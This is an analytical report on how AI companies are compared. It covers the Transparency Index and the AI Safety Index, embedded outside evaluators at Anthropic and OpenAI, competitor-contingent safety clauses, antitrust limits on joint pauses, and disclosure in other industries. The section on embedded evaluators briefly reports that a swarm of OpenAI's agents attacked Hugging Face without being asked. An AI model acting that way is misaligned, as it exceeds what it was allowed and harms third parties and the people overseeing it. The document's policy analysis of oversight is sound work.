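The best evidence that disclosure declined comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI had named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but no longer named its provider. Meta stated what kind of chip it used but no longer how many. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and for its new model it gave no figures for computing power, energy or carbon emissions. Its emissions figure, a highlight of the 2024 edition, appeared in that edition only.

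Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is the strongest evidence of a real decline, because Meta wrote its own report in both years. For Llama 2, the model it submitted in 2024, it had published a technical report that listed the kinds of harmful answer it was trying to prevent. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose such a list anywhere else. Mistral fell further, from 55 to 18, but the researchers had to compile its 2025 report, and its flagship had changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. Some large developers' scores therefore reflect a real decline, but the fall in the average greatly exaggerates it.

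### IBM at the top, xAI at the bottom

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. It earned every point for what goes into a model, and it was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. It also disclosed that it had spent about $10 million on building Granite 3 8B. Almost all of its answers followed the format of the sample answers that the researchers had sent out. IBM was writing to suit the scoring, but its answers still gave readers real information.

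Companies can copy much more from each other on transparency than on risk management. In 2024, 96 of the 100 transparency indicators were met by at least one company, so a company that matched the best on every indicator would have scored 96. The equivalent score in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks was 54%.

IBM is a poor example for OpenAI, though. A $10 million model is cheap for this industry, and IBM probably gives away little of commercial value by describing it. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM also has more to gain from disclosure, because it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. The four companies that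 sell mainly to businesses averaged more than twice the score of those that serve both businesses and consumers, which fits the idea that business customers are the ones who read comparisons.

Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, scorecards lead low-ranked companies to improve only until they reach the middle, and don't start the "race to the top" that Alaga and colleagues hoped for.

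The history of the Index gives this some support. Amazon had the lowest score of 2023, 12, then rose to 41 and stayed about there. But very low scores tend to rise the next time anyway. AI21, also near the bottom in 2023, rose far past the middle, and Meta's score halved. The five companies in the cluster might also have scored about the same if none of them had ever looked at the Index, because they are similar businesses, with plenty of staff to write usage policies and strong legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about training data.

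A company can also avoid the bottom of a scorecard by refusing to take part. Inflection was among the three weakest companies in 2023 and declined to take part in 2024. The researchers contacted xAI in 2024, but it submitted no report and so got no score. In 2025 they partly closed this loophole by scoring six companies that had submitted no report, including xAI. Ten others, among them Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, still got no score. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

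xAI's 14 was already out of date when it appeared. The researchers had scored Grok 3, the flagship of May 2025, and by December xAI had been publishing model cards for almost four months. A scorecard that takes a year to produce, as this one did, is slow to reward a company that improves.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a broader scorecard to assess how responsibly companies develop and release advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The evidence includes company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports, and answers to a 35-question survey.

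Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are academics, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain grades. The standards are absolute, so it is possible for every company to pass or for every company to fail.

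| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Answered the survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

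The letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's fall to a C could have been as little as 0.02 of a point. The Institute's report lists the grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Four companies had a D in winter, so a modest gain by Meta, together with the fall of xAI and Z.ai, was enough to move it from sixth place to fourth.

Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, more testing, and rewards for people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe. Seven months earlier, Meta's score on the Transparency Index had halved. Both results can be right, because the index covered what Meta disclosed about Llama 4, while the reviewers looked mostly at how Meta manages risk. Meta's critics and its press office can therefore each cite the scorecard they prefer.

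xAI's fall from D to F has several possible causes. It did not return the survey, for the first time since the Index began. Reviewers said that its risk assessments had "gaping holes", and they cited Grok's mass production of sexualised images, which happened after the winter edition came out. The Institute had also added two indicators since then, on military uses of AI and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so the images had a more obvious place in the grading.

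Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in its domain equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 of a point to a company's overall score. xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so it could conceivably have avoided an F by answering the survey, without making any of its products safer. But its earlier D required at least 1.0, so its score fell by at least 0.35, and the survey indicator can explain only a small part of that drop.

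On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest. The 2025 winter edition came out in December, so another may follow soon. Until then, xAI's F and Meta's D+ are each based on a single round of grading.

### Did any company change a practice because of its score?

The Transparency Index has changed companies' practices, if publishing information counts as a practice. The 2024 disclosures are the clearest example, and a later one concerns protections against the theft of AI models. In 2023, most large US developers promised the White House that they would secure their models' weights (the trained parameters). Wang and colleagues scored how well 16 companies had kept their White House commitments and found the least evidence that they had kept this one. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had made nothing public about it. Wan and colleagues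 report that 8 of the 13 companies they examined now describe their protections against theft, and that the Index led some of them to do so.

The two studies cover different companies, so comparing the fractions does not show how the same companies changed. The improvement is also in what the public knows about security, and nobody tested whether the weights had become harder to steal.

There is less evidence that the AI Safety Index has changed anything. The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways each company could raise its next score "with relatively modest effort", such as Z.ai publishing a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Meta having its framework audited. Several companies did publish fuller frameworks before the summer edition, but the Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. A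 company facing a fine under SB 53 or European law would have reason to write a framework regardless of its grade.

The survey has a more direct effect because the Future of Life Institute publishes the answers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. According to the Institute, Meta and Google DeepMind had at least shared details through the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

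A good grade does not seem to stop a company from backing away from a promise. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place in the edition whose reviewers criticised it for weakening its pledge to pause development. Its grade might have been higher without that change, but readers mostly see the rank. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) began its summary with Anthropic's top score before mentioning that the industry as a whole was failing. The easiest way for a company in that position to keep the headline is to stay slightly ahead of OpenAI.

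Interviews could reveal more than scores about whether a ranking influences companies. Bommasani and colleagues point to Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of an older index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the publisher's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. AI companies seldom publicly explain why they change a policy, so someone would have to ask the staff who pushed for the change whether a low score helped them.

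### Paperwork and discretion

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that is careful but discloses little therefore gets a lower grade than it deserves.

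Openness can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its own staff's use of new models, and it revealed that testers had finished only after broad internal use. The Institute's report criticised this gap, while rivals that did the same and said nothing escaped criticism. Even so, the Institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers, so being open probably helped it overall.

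The usual reply to this objection is that a company selling a powerful product should produce evidence that it is careful. A lack of such evidence seems a fair reason for a low grade, but it does not justify concluding that the company is careless. News coverage of a failing grade tends not to make this distinction.

A related worry is that scorecards reward paperwork. The Transparency Index is more exposed to this because it awards points for documents by definition, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite critics who warn that companies can game transparency. But the AI Safety Index also gave companies with no safety framework of their own some credit for signing international commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

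The AI Safety Index has a partial defence, however, because its reviewers can consider a company's conduct as well as its written policies. They found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, which would have earned the points on a fixed checklist, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other efforts to suppress dissent.

Reviewers can do this only because they have discretion, which has its own problems. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers largely agreed or the average hides a dispute. The panel gained a member in summer 2026, which could have shifted some grades slightly. With the Transparency Index, anyone can look up why xAI lost a particular point and argue with the decision. A company that wants to contest a D+ from the Institute's panel has much less information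 to use. Scores may not be able to be both easy to check and hard to game, because strict rules make checking and gaming easier, and expert judgement makes both harder.

### A scorecard from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute also has an interest, though it comes from advocacy rather than from owning shares in a competitor. The slogan on its home page is "Fighting for a human future", and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company with excellent tests could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the ban. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, has a similar interest as the founder of the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework in February 2026.

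The Institute can answer that it leaves the grading to outsiders, publishes the evidence they used, and counts the statement as only one of 37 indicators. The company ranking also looks much like those of less committed observers. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first, and xAI came last or nearly last on both indexes.

Some of this agreement is less independent than it looks. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, publishes ratings of companies' safety frameworks. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute used these four headings for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its reviewers did the scoring. If SaferAI had misread a framework, the Institute's reviewers could easily have repeated the mistake. For technical safety research, the Institute also relied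 on tracking by AI Lab Watch, whose author wrote the harshest criticism of xAI's framework.

The choice of scale also affects how a score comes across. The Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, while Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier version 34%. The framework may have improved in between, but a B− sounds like decent work and 34% sounds like a failure, so a journalist's story could depend on which figure they saw.

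Benchmarks feed into only one of the Institute's six domains, and the Transparency Index does not test models at all. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models did worst. On the Transparency Index, developers of open-weight models had scored higher on average than developers of closed ones. The two projects did not cover the same models, so the results don't contradict each other, but a customer who used the transparency ranking to choose a safe agent could easily choose a less safe one.

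## When AI companies cite each other to tighten or loosen safeguards

An AI developer can cite a rival's safeguard as a reason to add one of its own, or a rival's lack of safeguards as a reason to do less. Several developers' safety frameworks include a competitor-contingent clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard or decline to pause depending on what rivals do.

### How safety frameworks spread

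Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and hoped others would copy it. A year later Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that the goal had been to offer an example from which other companies "might draw inspiration". OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and attached safeguards to them.

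The order and the shared design suggest imitation, but governments were also asking for such documents. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks that month, though xAI's was a draft. The deadline explains the timing better than rivalry does, though the governments had probably taken the idea from companies that already had frameworks.

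Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. His account fits the idea that developers care about their reputation with scarce researchers. But he names neither a practice nor a company, and he has a reason to believe the account because it helps justify building a technology he considers dangerous.

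### Evaluators inside the company

In summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Outside evaluators had usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

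On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction was in the news at the time. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and called on governments to make other developers do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access.

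OpenAI and Anthropic took longer to put this into practice. Within a week, an open letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set out conditions for both companies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). As of 22 September, OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms of access (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving access to staff of the evaluator METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

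The table draws on three accounts of the terms. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarised Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements with OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
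| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, including four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo needs to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
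| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

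OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Two strengths of its programme are that it brings in four organisations with different skills and that METR can set its own priorities within its assignment. That assignment is the largest run OpenAI has done of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. That may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company.

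Anthropic's arrangement is also less open in practice than it sounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. But METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

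METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described narrow categories for redaction, fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. The assessment may have had separate terms, but if it did not, Anthropic could redact much more than its announcement implied.

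### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Altman's promise is unusually good evidence that one AI company imitated another. He made it on the same day Amodei made his, and used the same unusual phrase about employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

The programme that OpenAI set up two months later may have had other causes. In late September both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack. It was already used to outside scrutiny, since it had joined Anthropic, Google and Meta that February in a pilot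 that gave METR access to the companies' most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

Public alarm and the threat of legislation probably explain why both companies let evaluators in. Anthropic's example better explains why OpenAI chose to embed them, because a company can work with outside auditors without embedding them. Apollo and others had also argued for embedding, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. OpenAI copied the promise within hours, but the access it later granted was more limited.

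### Clauses that allow a company to do less

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

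OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment publicly is useful because it would let critics challenge the company's reasoning, though SB 53 now requires much the same. The other conditions are easier to meet than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, the overall risk is already high, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. Almost any safeguard is also more protective than none. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

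Anthropic's change in February 2026 attracted more attention because it concerned pausing. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

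Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (2026, version 3.4), but it promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

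Anthropic's own plans match its industry-wide recommendations more closely for some dangers than for others. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, it expects to keep meeting its recommendation. For models that can do the work of its research staff, it recommends security strong enough to stop most attacks by leading state hackers, but it plans to complete ambitious security research projects that may or may not provide that protection.

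The new policy also commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's reporting. This commitment also depends on what competitors do, but it could force Anthropic to do more. The company would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April, Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification does not restore the old promise.

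The old promise also had an exception, in a footnote to the 2025 policy. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had too easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". That was understandable, since the promise was in the opening summary and the exception only in a footnote.

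The same employee said they hoped other companies would loosen their policies in similar ways, just as Anthropic had wanted rivals to imitate its original policy. Version 3 also made improvements, introducing regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and public goals for safety work, so a rival that copied all of it would become more transparent while promising less.

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was looser than OpenAI's clause because Google did not promise to announce a change or stay ahead of the weakest rival.

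Meta's first framework, published the same month, defined critical risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the attack. The framework did not tie Meta's safeguards to those of its rivals, but this definition could have a similar effect. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised all four companies for weakening their commitments to pause.

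### Would one company's restraint achieve anything?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful company stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

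There is some evidence for the companies' view. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

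The companies' argument is most convincing for risks where an attacker can choose which model to use. If three companies have equally capable models that could help someone make a weapon, and one of them has no safeguards, a would-be attacker will use that one, so strict safeguards at the other two achieve little.

Now suppose the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. Say each company independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this way without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. These invented figures give the following totals.

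| Companies with safeguards | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| One | 19.8% |
| Two | 11.8% |
| All three | 3.0% |

Here one careful company cuts the total by more than seven percentage points even if its rivals do nothing, so a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for dropping a safeguard. The table leaves out the companies' argument about pace, which is that a safeguard that slows a careful developer could let a careless one take the lead. This argument is stronger against a long pause than against a safeguard like better monitoring of a company's own agents, which need not slow the company much.

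Critics worry that competitor-contingent clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Each company can cite that rival as a reason to do less, and once it does less, the next company can cite it too. The least careful company has no reason to improve, since the others have promised to move closer to its level. Felstead adds that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it is the one that should keep going.

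If each company will hold back only when the others do, it may also happen that none of them starts. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, within days of each other. The Future of Life Institute noted that a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to move first. These conditions are reasonable for a pause that would cost billions, but a company gives up very little by supporting a pause on terms it does not expect anyone to meet.

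A company that proposes a joint slowdown may also have commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the case against acting alone has limits. Seven months after it dropped its unilateral promise to pause, it made another unilateral promise, to let in evaluators, and OpenAI followed at least in part. Embedding six people is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a new model. So developers seem able to lead on safeguards that require little sacrifice, even when they won't lead on more demanding ones.

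### What antitrust law allows

If no company will act alone, companies could agree on a common standard, but US law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether the purpose was good. Felstead explains that courts could treat a joint pause this way because it is an agreement not to develop or sell products.

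The legal risk grows as the arrangement becomes more effective. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal agreement to pause carries the most. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test would still stop a competitor's work. Firm commitments, notification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

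Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to be willing to litigate for years to find out.

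Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated public support by the companies' leaders for slowing development as an illegal agreement among competitors. On Felstead's analysis, the subscribers would need to show an actual agreement, and several executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. The suit could still make executives more reluctant to publicly endorse a rival's safeguard.

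Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* distinguishes embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could adopt alone, from joint limits on the pace of progress, some of which he called "legally challenging" without government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

A waiver has its own risk, which is that companies could use safety talks as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead opposes a general exemption. He would prefer guidance from regulators on when a pause might be lawful or, best of all, a statute that required developers to stop at defined thresholds. Companies that stopped to comply with such a statute would not be conspiring with each other. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most also opposed a formal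 exemption but welcomed guidance.

The law therefore favours the kind of comparison critics make. An advocacy group can ask OpenAI to match Anthropic's terms for METR, and OpenAI can agree without talking to Anthropic.

### Choosing the reference company

Comparing companies' safeguards raises standards only if the better company is the reference. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 30, 60 and 90. If critics persuade everyone to match the best, all three end up at 90. If each company promises only to stay ahead of the weakest, the leader can fall to 31 and keep its promise. In both cases, the companies start with the same scores and can claim to have considered what their rivals do.

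Anthropic's promise to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts has the same ambiguity. The promise is demanding only if it means the best competitor on each safeguard, rather than a typical one. OpenAI's clause is clearer because its point of comparison is the developer that released a dangerous system without comparable protections. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5 as unrestricted. A critic might respond by asking SpaceXAI to copy OpenAI's safeguards, but if Grok had crossed one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, OpenAI could have cited the same advertising as a reason to weaken those safeguards.

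## Public rankings and disclosure in other industries

About a dozen companies lead AI development, and they tend to face the same lawsuits, regulators and headlines at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a public comparison changed anything. The Gender Shades auditors ran into this problem when they had only two companies their audit had not named to use for comparison. Restaurants, workplaces and hospitals number in the thousands, so economists can compare those that faced publicity with similar ones that did not. Their results are mixed, and the evidence for the most famous success now looks weaker than it once did.

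### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window. Scores of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but now customers could see the result before they sat down.

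Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards for restaurants. Where the cards were compulsory, the average inspection score rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by less than 1% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The revenue result is fairly strong because inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group.

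The rise in scores is weaker evidence, since inspectors may have become more lenient. After the cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which lenient scoring cannot reduce, and estimated that compulsory cards had cut admissions by 20%.

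Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that the illness finding came up in 61% of the policy debates they identified. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness, they found a different explanation for the drop in illness. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single large egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and illness was already falling when grading began in 1998. It fell just as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

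| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely spared. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern California counties, they found the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

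In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have benefited neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the cards would have had to protect diners across ten counties within the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had visited most restaurants in Los Angeles.

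The critics have the stronger argument, but they have not shown that the cards did nothing for health. Los Angeles had only a few hundred such hospital admissions a year, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The case therefore still shows that customers responded to the grades and that scores went up, but it no longer shows that fewer people fell ill.

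Grades can also lose their meaning over time. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. That could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and erratic scoring in New York.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that publicity can make people safer comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers for hazards. In May 2009 its regional offices began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever a fine reached about $40,000. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. A site fined $41,000 was therefore much like one fined $39,000, but more likely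 to appear in the local paper.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to study how press releases affected nearby workplaces that OSHA had not named. The 2017 draft of the paper gives the calculation. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because regional offices often ignored the rule. At later inspections, workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of a site just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations on average than those near a site just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of issuing a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, which is a 73% drop from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

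The improvement lasted at least three years. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, which is consistent with managers reacting to news about their own trade. Serious accidents seem to have fallen too. In the three years after a fine above the threshold, nearby workplaces in the same sector had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by several workers going to hospital. That estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

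Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, gave a figure of at least 40, while Johnson's 2022 slides report effects up to 50 kilometres away. The wider area probably explains most of the difference. By either estimate, one press release achieves far more than one extra inspection, though OSHA could write a release only after inspecting the site.

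Employers did not concentrate on the violations described in the press release, as they might have if they were trying to guess what inspectors would look for next. This suggests they were not just reacting to a reminder that OSHA inspects and fines employers. Johnson instead points to workers, because compliance improved where unions were strong and not where they were weak. Places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways, so this explanation is less secure than the main result. Business customers may also have mattered. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A former OSHA director also said that company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

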